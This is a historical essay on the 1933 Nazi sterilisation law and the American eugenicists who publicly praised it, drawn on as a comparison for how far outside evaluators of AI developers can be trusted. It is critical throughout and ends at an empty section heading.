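# Foreign experts who praised the Nazi sterilisation law, and outside evaluators who vouch for AI systems

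## The 1933 German sterilisation law and the outsiders who judged it

Germany enacted the Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring on 14 July 1933, and it took effect on 1 January 1934. It set up special courts that could order people sterilised, by force if necessary, and surgeons carried out some 300,000 to 400,000 operations under it before 1945. American eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, read the law, visited its courts and praised it in print, and the Nazi government reprinted their praise.

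Praise of this kind is a form of vouching, in which an outsider relies on their expertise to state publicly that a law, system or organisation is sound. Developers, the companies that build and release AI models, now look for outsiders who will vouch for their models and safety work. In both cases, readers who cannot check for themselves have to rely on an expert's word, and they need to know how the expert came to give it. The comparison concerns this practical difficulty and does not liken AI companies to the Nazi state, or the people who test AI models to eugenicists.

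### Eugenics before 1933

*Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on the German psychiatrist Franz Kallmann, traces eugenics back to Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin who studied Britain's upper classes and attributed their position to superior inheritance. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Sterilization*, eugenicists blamed crime and poverty on heredity rather than environment and proposed sterilisation as one remedy. Their statistics could not support that conclusion because, as *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* points out, the methods did not separate causes from associations, or nature from nurture. The physicians Alfred Ploetz and Wilhelm Schallmayer laid the foundations of German eugenics, known as racial hygiene, around 1890. *Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination*, a study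 of one German city, describes the journal that Ploetz started in 1904 as a central outlet for eugenic theory.

By 1933 eugenics was respectable in much of the West, though far from universally accepted. Denmark already had a national sterilisation law, and Bachrach (2004) also lists laws in western Canadian provinces and certain Swiss cantons. The Catholic Church had formally opposed such operations in a papal encyclical of December 1930, and a British sterilisation bill failed in Parliament in 1931.

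The United States had the longest experience of sterilisation. Popenoe's January 1934 survey, *The Progress of Eugenic Sterilization*, listed 27 states with a sterilisation law, starting with Indiana in 1907. Harry Sharp, a doctor at an Indiana reformatory, had begun operating on inmates in 1899, before any statute existed, relying only on their consent. Some states rarely used their laws. Washington and California both legislated in 1909, but by 1 January 1933 Washington had recorded 30 operations and California 8,504, more than half the national total of 16,066. Popenoe took these figures from the Human Betterment Foundation, the pro-sterilisation body he worked for. Bachrach writes that German racial hygienists cited the American experience in support of their own proposals before 1933. How much the Nazi law owed to it is disputed.

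The US Supreme Court had also approved the American laws. In 1924 Virginia had authorised the superintendents of certain state institutions to have inmates sterilised, and the state's side chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, as a test case. In *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) upheld the order against her, with one justice dissenting. He described the procedure, which required a sworn petition from the superintendent to the institution's board, notice to the inmate and a guardian, and a hearing with written evidence, and which allowed appeals to two levels of state court. He wrote that throughout this process "the rights of the patient are most carefully considered."

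Holmes said much less about the substance of the law than about its procedure. Virginia's legislature had declared that heredity plays an important part in insanity and "imbecility", and the lower court had found that Buck would probably have children "likewise afflicted". Holmes wrote that the Supreme Court could not say as a matter of law that these grounds did not exist, and that if they existed they justified the operation. He compared it to compulsory vaccination and added that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." The Court had examined the procedure closely but accepted the claim about heredity without testing it, so anyone who later cited the ruling as proof that sterilisation laws were sound was relying on an untested claim.

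### The law step by step

In 1932, officials of the Weimar Republic, the German state before Hitler, drafted a sterilisation law that required consent. Hitler's cabinet adopted a compulsory law within six months of his taking office. *Eugenical Sterilization in Germany* (1933) gave American readers a full English translation of the law that autumn. It appeared in Eugenical News, the journal of the main American eugenics societies.

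Paragraph 1 set the test. A court could order sterilisation if a person had a hereditary disease and medical experience made it highly probable that the person's descendants would suffer serious physical or mental defects. The statute then named eight conditions that counted as hereditary disease: congenital feeblemindedness, schizophrenia, manic-depressive illness, hereditary epilepsy, Huntington's chorea, hereditary blindness, hereditary deafness and severe hereditary physical deformity. Severe alcoholism was a ninth ground. The American translation has "hereditary feeblemindedness" where the German has *angeborener Schwachsinn*, feeblemindedness present from birth. A condition can be present from birth without being inherited, so on this point American readers saw a narrower law than the one German courts applied. (On alcoholism the error ran the other way, because the translator dropped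 the word "severe".)

Over half of the sterilisation orders in the law's early years were for congenital feeblemindedness, according to a University of Oregon summary of figures from the historian Henry Friedlander. Doctors diagnosed it broadly. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes tests that supposedly measured intelligence or social conformity, and sterilisations of people whom police officers or social workers had labelled "asocial". Benzenhoefer and Ackermann (2015), in *Die Zahl der Verfahren*, conclude that the law's wording on feeblemindedness and alcoholism left wide scope for a "social diagnosis".

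A case began with an application. The person concerned could apply, or a legal representative could do so with the consent of the guardianship court, and a doctor had to certify that the person understood what sterilisation meant. The district's public health physician could also apply, as could the head of a hospital, asylum or prison for anyone held there. An order of 5 December 1933 required every licensed doctor, and others who treated or advised the sick, such as midwives, to report suspected cases to the public health physician, who then decided whether to apply.

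A Hereditary Health Court, attached to an ordinary local court, decided each case. Its members were a presiding judge, a public health physician and another doctor "particularly versed in Eugenics", in the journal's translation. The court decided by majority, so the two doctors could outvote the judge. A public health physician who had applied for the sterilisation could not sit on the court for that case. Hearings were closed to the public. Doctors had to testify regardless of professional confidentiality, and anyone involved who broke the secrecy of the proceedings risked up to a year in prison. The court had to give written reasons.

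The applicant, the public health physician and the person facing sterilisation could each appeal within a month, so an official could challenge a refusal to sterilise. The amended text in the Reichsgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Verhütung erbkranken Nachwuchses* (1933) shows that the government had cut the month to 14 days by February 1936. An appeal suspended the operation, and a higher court, again of one judge and two doctors, gave the final ruling.

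Under paragraph 12, the surgeon then had to operate even against the person's will, unless that person alone had applied. The public health physician made the arrangements with the police, and "direct force may be used" if other measures failed, according to the Nuremberg prosecutors' translation reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933). The surgeon could not be the doctor who had applied or one who had sat on the case. The state paid for the hearing. Health insurance or welfare usually paid for the surgery, but people with neither had to pay anything above a basic rate themselves.

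On paper, then, the law had a specialised court, reasoned judgments, a right of appeal and rules against conflicts of interest. In practice, only "Aryan" doctors could sit on the 205 courts, and the Nazi Party made the appointments or was consulted on them, according to *Sterilisation on eugenic grounds in the Opole region*. Doctors were also moving quickly towards the party. Eckart (2023) counts 2,786 members of the National Socialist German Doctors' League in January 1933, out of about 50,000 doctors in the country, and 11,000 by October. The rule against judging one's own application could also fail. Rohloff, in a dissertation on the asylum at Uchtspringe in central Germany, cites a Dr Burmeister of Quedlinburg, a public health physician who filed many applications, wrote the medical opinions on them and then sat on the court in Halberstadt that decided them. A foreign reader with only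 the text of the law could not have learned any of this from it.

### How many people

The usual estimate is that about 400,000 people were sterilised. The Bundestag's *Aufarbeitung von NS-„Euthanasie“ und Zwangssterilisationen* (2024) summarises a June 2024 motion in which four parliamentary groups repeated this figure. The figure comes from the historian Gisela Bock, who estimated 360,000 operations within Germany's 1937 borders and 40,000 in annexed territory. She used official numbers up to the middle of 1937. Benzenhoefer and Ackermann object that she gave round estimates for the years after that without saying how she reached them.

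Benzenhoefer and Ackermann's own recount is lower. National figures survive for 1934 to 1936, when 261,883 applications led to 168,989 sterilisations, more than ten times the American total up to 1933. For nine court districts with records for the later years, they worked out what share of each district's cases fell before 1937, then used those shares to scale up the national figure. This gave an average of about 436,000 cases. They had two measures of the proportion of cases that ended in an operation, 64.5 and 70.1 per cent, which give 281,000 and 306,000 sterilisations. They settled on the midpoint, about 294,000, and added 10,000 to 20,000 for the annexed territories, for a total of slightly more than 300,000.

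This estimate is better documented, but it is not firm. The nine districts are not a representative sample, and estimates based on single districts range from 366,000 to 528,000 cases. The evidence hardly allows anything more precise than a range of 300,000 to 400,000. That range excludes operations with no basis in the law, such as those on at least 385 multiracial children and teenagers from the Rhineland, whom doctors sterilised by the end of 1937 in a secret Gestapo programme.

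Deaths from the operations are even harder to count. The Reich Justice Ministry recorded 437 for 1934 to 1936, and official statistics published in 1936 gave 367 deaths among 81,994 women, or 0.45 per cent. The highest estimate in common use, which Rohloff takes from Bock, is 5,000 to 6,000 women and up to 600 men. If roughly half of those sterilised were women, Bock's figure implies that 2.5 to 4 per cent of the women died, many times the official rate. Medical journals in 1935 were still reporting death rates of up to 5 per cent for women, so her figure is not absurd. Bock blames the coercion, since surgeons were anaesthetising and operating on people who were resisting them. Her estimate is probably the best available for the whole period, and the 437 recorded deaths are a minimum.

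### From sterilisation to killing

The Nazi state later murdered an estimated 300,000 people with disabilities and mental illnesses, according to the same Bundestag motion. The 1933 law did not authorise killing, and the organisers of the murders did not use the Hereditary Health Courts to choose victims. The psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the lawyer Karl Binding had already argued in 1920 for killing "incurable" patients.

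The sterilisation and killing programmes shared personnel mainly through the Reich Interior Ministry, whose health department administered sterilisation. Arthur Gütt, the doctor in charge of the department, wrote the official commentary on the law, *Gesetz zur Verhütung erbkranken Nachwuchses* (1934), with the psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin and the lawyer Falk Ruttke. Herbert Linden, another doctor in the department, became one of the planners of the killing programme in 1939. That autumn the ministry began sending asylums a registration form for each patient, and medical assessors marked the forms to decide who would die. The forms went to asylum directors, whose office had entitled them to apply for sterilisations since 1934. Horst Schumann moved in the opposite direction, running two of the killing centres before he sterilised prisoners at Auschwitz with X-rays.

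### The American outsiders

Most of the Americans who vouched for the law belonged to a small set of overlapping organisations. The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, had collected family histories since 1910, and its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, had written a model sterilisation law for American states. The Eugenics Research Association was a membership society for eugenics researchers, while the American Eugenics Society addressed the general public. The businessman E. S. Gosney set up the Human Betterment Foundation in Pasadena to study sterilisation in California and promote it elsewhere. *Sterilization for human betterment* (Gosney and Popenoe, 1929) summarised the results of 6,000 operations in California.

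Readers at the time would have considered these people experts. They knew the American statutes and the surgical results, and they had spent years arguing for laws like the German one. Eugenical News called the new statute "clean-cut, direct and 'model'" and held that a person's opinion of the Nazi government did not enter into an evaluation of it. Kuhl's *The Nazi connection*, a history of these ties, describes American eugenicists who, after the war had begun, still disapproved of Hitler's totalitarian government but not of his sterilisation law.

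Some American newspaper editors judged the law differently. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, they noted the scale of the policy and feared that "Hitlerites" would use it against Jews and political opponents. The editors had no special knowledge of heredity, but they asked who would use the law, a question the eugenicists had ruled out.

### Outside judges of AI systems

Three kinds of outside body now judge AI developers. An evaluator tests an AI model or examines a developer's safety work. An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, and a certifier issues a certificate saying that the developer meets one. One organisation can do all three jobs. An evaluator may have some freedom to decide what to look for, whereas an auditor checks what the standard specifies and can do that perfectly well even if the standard leaves out the main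 danger. Eugenical News was working more like an auditor when it compared the German text with Laughlin's model law and found a close match.

AI developers have several reasons to want outside judgement. They know far more about their models than customers or governments do, but they profit when people believe the models are safe, so their own assurances count for little. Outsiders can also find faults that staff have missed or stopped noticing. Some buyers and regulators require an external check before they accept a product. A favourable report is also good publicity, which gives the developer an interest in who writes it and on what terms.

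Whether such a report should be believed depends partly on the evaluator's independence, meaning freedom from ties of money, career, friendship or shared belief that could change the conclusion. It also depends on access, meaning what the evaluator may see, test, ask and publish, and for how long. The American eugenicists did not need German pay to reach a favourable verdict, because they already believed in sterilisation, and those who had only the statute could not see how the courts worked. The question for both the 1930s and the present is when an expert's approval gives the public real information about the thing approved, and when it only lends that thing the expert's good name.

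## Eugenical News reviews the text of the law

Eugenical News put the German law on the front page of its September–October 1933 issue, about two months after the law's publication and before any Hereditary Health Court had heard a case. The unsigned reviewer worked from the statute and some press reports. Otto Kiep, Germany's consul general in New York, supplied the German text. The translator, A. Hellmer, was probably the Alice Hellmer whom Kuhl describes as an assistant to Harry Laughlin. The reviewer judged the law against a model law written by Laughlin, who was one of the journal's three editors.

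### "Clean-cut, direct and 'model'"

Laughlin published his "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law" in 1922, after concluding that most state laws were either too badly drafted to survive in court or too confusing to use. Wellerstein reproduces the text in *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"* and notes that Virginia based its 1924 law on it. The Supreme Court upheld the Virginia law in *Buck v. Bell*. The reviewer called the German statute "model", in quotation marks, as a reference to Laughlin's work, and wrote that to anyone who knew the American history, the German text "reads almost like" Laughlin's model law. The two texts overlapped, but less than the reviewer's comparison suggests.

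| | Laughlin's model law (1922) | Germany's 1933 law |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Ten "socially inadequate" classes, including criminals, drug users, orphans, paupers and people with tuberculosis | Eight conditions classed as hereditary disease, plus severe alcoholism |
| Test of heredity | At least a quarter of the person's possible children would probably be socially inadequate, or at least half would carry the defect | A great probability of serious physical or mental defects in the person's descendants |
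| Who starts a case | A full-time State Eugenicist, or any adult citizen if that official fails to act | The person, a legal representative, the public health physician or the head of an institution |
| Who decides | An ordinary court, with a jury of six if either side asks for one | A special court of one judge and two doctors |
| Lawyer for the person | The court appoints one at the state's expense if necessary | No provision |
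| Appeal | A fresh hearing under the ordinary civil rules | A higher court of one judge and two doctors |

The German list was shorter, and Kuhl calls the German law slightly more moderate than Laughlin's proposal. But its procedure was harsher, because it had no jury and no state-paid lawyer. Laughlin's text gave the decision to an ordinary "court of record", although Kuhl writes that both laws left it to a special court. The "specialized courts" that the reviewer admired were therefore a German addition.

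The German law's heredity test was less precise than "clean-cut" suggests. The text gave no figure and did not define feeblemindedness. Laughlin had at least tried to put a number on the test. Nobody could have calculated his fractions for a trait like pauperism, but a defence lawyer could have demanded the calculation.

The reviewer also wrote that the law's standards were "social and genetical", but the statute contained no social standard. Social inadequacy was Laughlin's category, and the reviewer seems to have carried it over from the American text. The phrase described what the German courts later did better than it described the law itself.

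### "Nothing more could be desired"

The reviewer concluded that, legally, "nothing more could be desired", mainly because the law provided a court in which "the rights of the subject" were "duly represented". The statute, which Eugenical News printed directly after the review, gives little support for this. It allowed the court to order the person to appear but did not require the court to hear them. The reviewer also counted a guardian's petition as part of the law's "voluntary aspect", although a guardian could petition without the person's agreement.

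Hellmer's translation also softened the clause on force. The journal printed "compulsory sterilization is admissible" where the translation in German History in Documents and Images has "direct force". American subscribers could see that the police would be involved, but not that the law expressly allowed physical force.

The more serious weakness was that, under paragraph 16 as Eugenical News printed it, government authorities nominated the members of the courts. Paragraph 17 let the interior minister, with the justice minister's consent, write the rules for carrying out the law. Hitler and both ministers had signed the law. Since March 1933 Hitler's cabinet had been able to legislate without parliament, and since April it had been dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome officials, including judges. A reader that autumn could have worked out, without visiting Germany, what kind of people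 such a government would nominate. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Law Authorizes Sterilization for Prevention of Hereditary Diseases* says the courts lent "an aura of due process" to decisions that were generally routine.

The reviewer added one caveat, that "like all laws its use will depend upon its enforcement", but did not pursue it. Eugenical News closed with a short passage saying that students of eugenics would be watching the legal standing of sterilisation in Germany, its use across a whole nation and its "biological efficiency", but the passage did not mention wrongful orders.

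### "Regardless of sex, race or religion"

According to the reviewer, the law applied equally to everyone with a listed condition, "regardless of sex, race or religion". The statute has no such clause and does not mention race or religion. Without a ban on considering them, a court could still let them influence a diagnosis. The closest wording is in Laughlin's model law, which covered people "regardless also of the personality, sex, age, marital condition, race, or possessions".

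By the autumn there was good reason to ask how Germany would apply a law that did not mention Jews. In June the government had introduced marriage loans for which both partners had to prove "Aryan" descent, as Facing History & Ourselves' *The Nazi Plan to Breed an "Aryan" Race* explains. On 7 July, a week before the sterilisation law passed, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) reported in *Sterilization of Jews Proposed in Magazine As Purge for Disease* (1933) that a magazine at Rostock University had proposed sterilising German Jews, falsely claiming that most Jews suffered from hereditary diseases. The proposal shows how the law might still be used against Jews, by diagnosing them with such diseases.

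Similar reports followed in the American press. *Sterilization Threat Chiefly Against Jews*, published by the JTA soon after the law passed, cited unnamed sources saying the Nazis meant to use the law to frighten Jewish families into emigrating. Enderis (1933) covered the law for the New York Times on 6 August in *Pure German Race Is Aim Of New Law*. Six days later, *Fears Sterilization Law* (1933), in the same paper, reported that the British science weekly Nature feared political abuse.

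The JTA's sources were largely wrong about the law's main target. Most people sterilised under it were not Jewish, and the regime drove Jews out by other means. But Kuhl notes that after 1937 the Nazi state sterilised members of ethnic and religious minorities, including Roma and the multiracial children from the Rhineland.

### Could the law become an "instrument of tyranny"?

The reviewer tried to answer these fears, arguing that anyone acquainted with English and American law would find it "difficult to see" how Germany could deflect the statute from its "purely eugenical purpose" and turn it against "non-Nordic races". American states had carried out more than 16,000 legal sterilisations, and the reviewer claimed that nobody had ever suggested that any of them was a eugenic mistake or the result of racial, religious or political prejudice. The reviewer added that American courts had taught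 the states to draft laws that were "practically proof against tyrannical misuse", and reasoned that the German law should be just as safe because it resembled them.

The absence of complaints was poor evidence. Many patients were inmates of institutions whom doctors had already labelled incompetent, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that many did not know about the operation. Those patients could not object to it. Carrie Buck's case had also involved a mistake that nobody in authority looked for. According to American Heritage's *Race Cleansing in America*, a friend of her foster parents had raped her, and the family sent her to an institution to have the baby out of sight. Laughlin almost certainly did not know this, yet he had called the possibility that her supposed feeblemindedness was not hereditary "exceptionally remote".

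The claim about the courts was wrong. Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* contains no finding about political, religious or racial persecution. *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic paper in Nuremberg, had welcomed the ruling, and JTA reported that the paper saw it as a simple way to solve "the Jewish question". Even perfect American safeguards would have depended on judges and legislators whom no single party controlled, which Germany no longer had.

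It is hard to establish how often German officials used the law against political opponents. *Appeals Against Sterilization*, an account by a foreign visitor, dismisses the idea that they did so as unfounded. But *Breeding the New German Race* (2023), by Facing History & Ourselves, recounts that the American educator Gregor Ziemer toured a German hospital where his guide told him surgeons had sterilised some women as "political enemies of the State". One guide's remark does not show how common the practice was.

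Still, the courts ordered hundreds of thousands of sterilisations for the purpose stated in the law's title, so most of the harm did not depend on misuse in the reviewer's sense. The reviewer considered whether Germany might depart from eugenics but assumed that eugenics was sound, as Holmes had assumed that Virginia's claims about heredity were true.

### Laughlin's interest in the verdict

Laughlin edited the journal with Charles Davenport, his superior at the Eugenics Record Office, and Roswell Johnson. It is uncertain whether he wrote the review himself, but he had much to gain from it. The reviewer wrote that American experience had "doubtless" guided the Germans, and that historians of law would one day see the American and German statutes together as a "mile stone". If so, Laughlin's draft had helped to shape the law of a major European power. The reviewer mentioned the "American model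 sterilization law" twice without naming its author. Many subscribers would have known who he was, but an outsider reading the issue could not have known that one of its editors had written the standard Germany was said to have met.

Laughlin also knew more about the Nazi government than the review suggests. Kuhl found that Laughlin had collected newspaper cuttings about the Nazis since before they took power, and that a file from 1933 and 1934 was titled "Hitler and the Jews". The file contains a New York Times report from May 1933 about a new Nazi race bureau. Someone has written in the margin that Hitler should be made an honorary member of the Eugenics Research Association. Historians disagree about whether the handwriting is Laughlin's.

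### Did the German drafters copy the American law?

The reviewer's "doubtless" has since been disputed. In his 1994 book Kuhl argues that American influence was strong. His best evidence is a letter of April 1933 in which Fritz Sauckel, the prime minister of Thuringia, told the Reich Interior Ministry that German legislators had to rely on foreign reports because they lacked experience of their own. Falk Ruttke, who helped write the official commentary on the law, also claimed that German experts had studied foreign practice carefully. According to Otto Wagener, a Nazi economic official, Hitler said he had read the laws of several American states "with great interest". Kuhl thinks access to American information helps explain how the government passed a law within six months. The historian Jonathan Spiro, quoted in Law & Liberty's *Eugenics, American Progressivism, and the 'German Idea of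 the State'*, goes further and calls the statute "quite consciously based on" Laughlin's model.

Egbert Klautke (2016), in *'The Germans Are Beating Us at Our Own Game'*, agrees that the Germans who advised on the law knew the American statutes well, especially those of California and Virginia. But he finds little evidence that they depended on American expertise. Eugenic thinking had circulated between countries for decades, and in his view German experts adapted these shared ideas. He considers it an oversimplification to trace Nazi racial policy to American origins.

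Klautke's caution seems justified on Laughlin's model law in particular. Sauckel's letter carries weight because he wrote it privately and before the law existed, but it concerns foreign experience in general. German officials could work from their own 1932 draft. They also had a motive to advertise American precedents, which made a compulsory law look respectable. Kuhl supports the resemblance to Laughlin's text by quoting the sentence from Eugenical News, and Law & Liberty prints the same sentence beside Spiro's judgement. Part of the case for Laughlin's influence therefore comes from a journal he edited.

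The inclusion of blind people in both Laughlin's 1922 list and the German law could easily be mistaken for borrowing, because earlier sterilisation bills had almost always left them out. Laughlin himself had excluded them in 1914 because they were "capable of education". Teicher (2019), in *Why Did the Nazis Sterilize the Blind?*, gives a German explanation for their inclusion in the law. Geneticists regarded hereditary blindness as indisputable proof that the laws of heredity applied to human disease. Together with deafness and Huntington's chorea, it gave legislators scientific cover for sterilising the mentally ill, where the evidence was much weaker.

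### Leon Whitney's praise for Hitler

Leon Whitney of the American Eugenics Society went further than the journal, which had judged the law separately from the government. On 22 December 1933, before any operations had taken place under the law, he told the Associated Press that it showed Hitler to be "one of the greatest statesmen and social planners in the world". *American Lauds Sterilization Law* (1933), the Daily Argus-Leader's report of his remarks, calls Whitney the society's former executive secretary, but Kuhl describes him as its secretary, speaking on its behalf, so it is not entirely clear whether he could speak for the society.

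In the same statement, Whitney complained that few American states had the courage to use the sterilisation laws they already had, and Germany gave him an example to hold up to them. He was not put off by the scale of Hitler's plan to sterilise 400,000 people, about 25 times the number of operations that American states had recorded by the start of 1933. He later credited a rise in public interest in eugenics mainly to newspaper coverage of the plan.

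In his 1934 book *The Case for Sterilization*, Whitney addressed the suspicion among American Jews that Hitler had designed the law for use against German Jews. He answered, much as the reviewer had, that the law covered only people with hereditary defects and that its purpose was "solely eugenic". He was equally sure that it was based on years of scientific research. Kuhl reports that this assurance came from Whitney's correspondence with German scientists who had been campaigning for sterilisation since the First World War.

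## Paul Popenoe and the Human Betterment Foundation

Paul Popenoe knew far more about sterilisation in practice than Leon Whitney did. He had spent years collecting figures on California's operations for the Human Betterment Foundation, and he read German. In July 1934, six months after the Hereditary Health Courts opened, he made the case for the new statute in *The German Sterilization Law*, an article in the Journal of Heredity. German officials were already using his California research to defend the statute, so he was judging a policy that his own work had helped to justify.

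### A journalist of heredity

Popenoe was not a trained geneticist. He majored in English at Stanford, took some biology courses, and left early to look after his father. His former academic adviser then asked him to edit the *Journal of Heredity*, according to Farley's *How the Sinister Study of Eugenics Legitimized Forced Sterilization*. For one of his first assignments, a report on California's five-year-old sterilisation law, he toured the state's asylums to inspect the inmates. The law allowed the directors of institutions to sterilise people against their will and even without their knowledge.

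Publication by the American Genetic Association gave the journal's articles on eugenics a scientific standing they did not always deserve. Hektoen International (2024) describes a 1923 issue that printed a portrait of a college-educated white family, with praise for its fertility. In 1924 Horace Mann Bond, a young African American psychologist, attacked the racial conclusions that eugenicists drew from the US Army's intelligence tests, pointing to the enormous gap between Black and white schools. He suggested that Popenoe's science did not merit serious consideration. The journal did little to moderate its claims in response.

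### The argument of July 1934

Popenoe began by arguing that the law was "no hasty improvisation of the Nazi regime", because eugenicists had been working towards it in discussions for many years. He wrote that, from one point of view, it was "merely an accident" that Hitler's government was the one ready to act on "the recommendations of specialists".

Popenoe then wrote that Hitler, "though a bachelor", had long believed in improving the race. In prison after his failed coup of 1923, "it is said", Hitler had obtained the two-volume textbook on heredity by Erwin Baur, Eugen Fischer and Fritz Lenz, the best-known statement of eugenics in German, and had "evidently studied it to good purpose". Popenoe supported this with passages from *Mein Kampf*. In one, Hitler says that only healthy people should become parents. In another, he predicts that preventing "defective" people from having children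 for 600 years would free mankind from immeasurable misery. Popenoe took this as a sign that Hitler did not expect quick results.

A third passage says that a state devoted to "its best racial elements must some day dominate the earth". Popenoe presented this as Hitler's conclusion and went straight on to discuss family wages and earlier marriage. American eugenicists often used "race" loosely to mean the hereditary quality of a whole population, so some readers may have taken the sentence as a remark about public health. Quoting it without comment is still odd in support of a law that critics feared the Nazis would use against Jews.

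After this introduction Popenoe printed the statute in full, in a different translation from the one in Eugenical News. He called it well drawn and thought that "in form" it could be considered better than the laws of most American states. His praise for the men behind it was warmer. *Eliminating the Inferior* (Mehler, 1987) quotes him as writing that the government was gathering "about it the recognized leaders of the eugenics movement" and relying largely on their advice, and that the policy they framed would direct Germany's destiny, in Hitler's phrase, "for the next thousand years". Kuhl paraphrases Popenoe as believing that scientific leadership was gaining importance in the Nazi hierarchy, but Popenoe's own words show that he meant leadership by eugenicists.

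Popenoe made the same case privately to L. C. Dunn, a geneticist who opposed Hitler's race policy. He told Dunn that the law was not "half-baked" but "the product of many years of consideration by the best specialists in Germany".

### Did the specialists' credentials make the law sound?

Popenoe was largely right that the idea had a long history. His January 1934 survey pointed to a book on sterilisation by the Catholic theologian Joseph Mayer, which had a 31-page bibliography of mainly German works from before 1927. Richard Goldschmidt complained that the Nazis "took over our entire plan of eugenic measures". He was a Jewish eugenicist whom they had forced out of his research post in Berlin, so he had no reason to flatter them.

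But the specialists had not agreed that sterilisation should be compulsory. Bryant (2012) describes an intense debate in Germany, from before the First World War through the Weimar years, over whether to legalise voluntary sterilisation, compulsory sterilisation or both. The official draft of 1932 had required consent. The Museum of Tolerance's *Coercive Sterilization in Nazi Germany*, a review of Gisela Bock's history, identifies compulsion as the new element in the 1933 law and reports her view that the government acted with secrecy and haste. Popenoe's phrase "many years of consideration" was therefore least true of the law's compulsory element.

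Hitler's cabinet could pass the sterilisation law without a parliament's consent. Earlier sterilisation bills had failed in the Prussian legislature in 1903, in the Reichstag in 1907 and 1925, and in Saxony in 1923. Frederick Osborn of the American Eugenics Society, who admired the German programme, conceded in 1937 that such rapid change "was possible only under a dictator". Popenoe treated the dictatorship as a coincidence, even though it had removed the legislators who might have voted against the law.

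The evidence for the story about Hitler's prison reading is weaker than Popenoe made it sound. He signalled that he was repeating hearsay, but wrote "evidently" in the same sentence. The story came from Fritz Lenz, one of the textbook's three authors, according to *Zur Genese des Gesetzes zur Verhütung erbkranken Nachwuchses* (Mazumdar, 2008), a review of a history of the law. Lenz may have been telling the truth, but he had an obvious interest in claiming Hitler as a reader.

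Kuhl says Popenoe used the story that Hitler had read the textbook closely to show that Hitler's policy was free of racism. Even if the story is true, it does not show this, because the book supplied some of the arguments for racism. Fangerau (2006), in *Human reproduction and eugenics as a public issue*, traced the book's reception through contemporary reviews. He concludes that it probably established racial hygiene as a scientific discipline and helped to legitimate Nazi racial politics and legislation.

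Popenoe also inferred the law's quality from the specialists' standing. Ernst Rüdin, who co-wrote the official commentary, was an internationally known psychiatrist and the kind of authority Popenoe had in mind. Mazumdar reports that Rüdin had already tailored his research methods to produce practical results that would maximise the number of people a sterilisation law covered. A reader who trusted the law because of Rüdin's research was therefore relying on work he had designed with such a law in mind.

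Expert involvement could also make the statute harsher. The law covered blind people largely because of the geneticists, although, as Teicher notes, few people thought the blind posed much of a threat to German society. The specialists' knowledge of genetics gave them no special ability to judge whether a court was independent or whether a state should use force.

Popenoe's readers could have found a serious objection to the science elsewhere. *The Swastika Sterilizes* (Amberson, 1934) attacked the law two months earlier in New Masses, an American Communist magazine, and mentioned Popenoe by name. Amberson discussed studies of twins and concluded that, in the cases examined, environment influenced scores on standard intelligence tests as much as heredity did. He admitted that good evidence was scarce and that some differences in the brain might be inherited. He was openly hostile to eugenics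 as practised under capitalism, but his point about the tests concerned feeblemindedness, the most common diagnosis in the German orders.

### "Conservative, sympathetic and intelligent administration"

Popenoe attached a condition to his praise, writing that the success of any such measure "naturally depends on conservative, sympathetic and intelligent administration". This caveat was more specific than the one in Eugenical News. Someone could have tested it by comparing the numbers of orders and refusals, reading the courts' written reasons, and talking to people who had been sterilised.

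He knew how much administration mattered, because his own survey had shown how differently Washington and California used laws of the same age. Wellerstein argues in *States of Eugenics* that historians have focused too much on ideas as the force behind sterilisation, and the contrast between these two states supports him. An American reader could learn very little from a statute that looked "well drawn" about what officials would do with it.

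In the article, Popenoe offered reassurance about administration by saying that the government had chosen good advisers. He told Dunn that he based his "rather favorable" impression on following the German scientific press closely, which few Americans could have done. But the courts' proceedings were secret, so the press was a poor substitute for seeing cases. Part of the press was also not independent, since the Reich Interior Ministry, which ran the sterilisation programme, was a publisher of the racial monthly Volk und Rasse. Popenoe himself remarked that changes under the Nazis had been "so frequent that it has been difficult to keep track of them".

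The first year's figures show what he might have looked for. The Ecclesiastical Review's *Sterilization Law in Germany* (1936) printed statistics from the German Justice Ministry, which had counted 84,525 applications in 1934, or one for every 772 inhabitants. The courts dealt with 64,466 of them by the end of the year. They ordered sterilisation in 56,244 cases and refused it in 3,692, so about 94 per cent of these rulings were for sterilisation. Nearly 4,000 people appealed, and 3,559 of the appeals failed.

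A high approval rate does not prove that the courts were careless, since public health physicians may have held back doubtful cases. The number of sterilisations is harder to reconcile with the word "conservative", because German courts ordered more than six times as many in one year as California had recorded between 1909 and the start of 1933. If all 205 courts were already operating, each decided about six cases a week on average.

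In July 1934, Popenoe could not have known the full-year totals. He had more information later, when he compared sterilisation laws in several countries, and Kuhl reports that Popenoe found favourable trends in the German law's first three years.

### What the California study measured

Popenoe's authority rested mainly on *Sterilization for Human Betterment*, his 1929 book with Gosney on the 6,000 California operations. A study of this kind can show whether patients survived the surgery and how they fared after leaving an institution, but not how many disabled children they would have had if they had not been sterilised. It also cannot show whether their conditions were hereditary, because it starts with people doctors had already diagnosed.

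Gosney and Popenoe also reported that the operations had reduced sex crimes. They were answering social reformers who feared that sterilised women would be more likely to become prostitutes. According to Kuhl, they could establish such a result in only one case. Even a large fall in offending would not have shown that the operations were responsible without a comparison with similar patients who left institutions without an operation, since supervision, marriage or growing older could have had the same effect.

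The Völkischer Beobachter, the Nazi Party's newspaper, nevertheless cited the study as proof of the "beneficial effects" of sterilisation laws. It stressed that almost half of the sterilised "feebleminded" women were or had been married. That figure might reassure someone who thought the operation ruined a woman's chances of marrying, but it had no bearing on heredity. It was also a reason to wonder how disabled these women had been, if so many of them could marry and live outside an institution.

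### From Pasadena to Berlin and back

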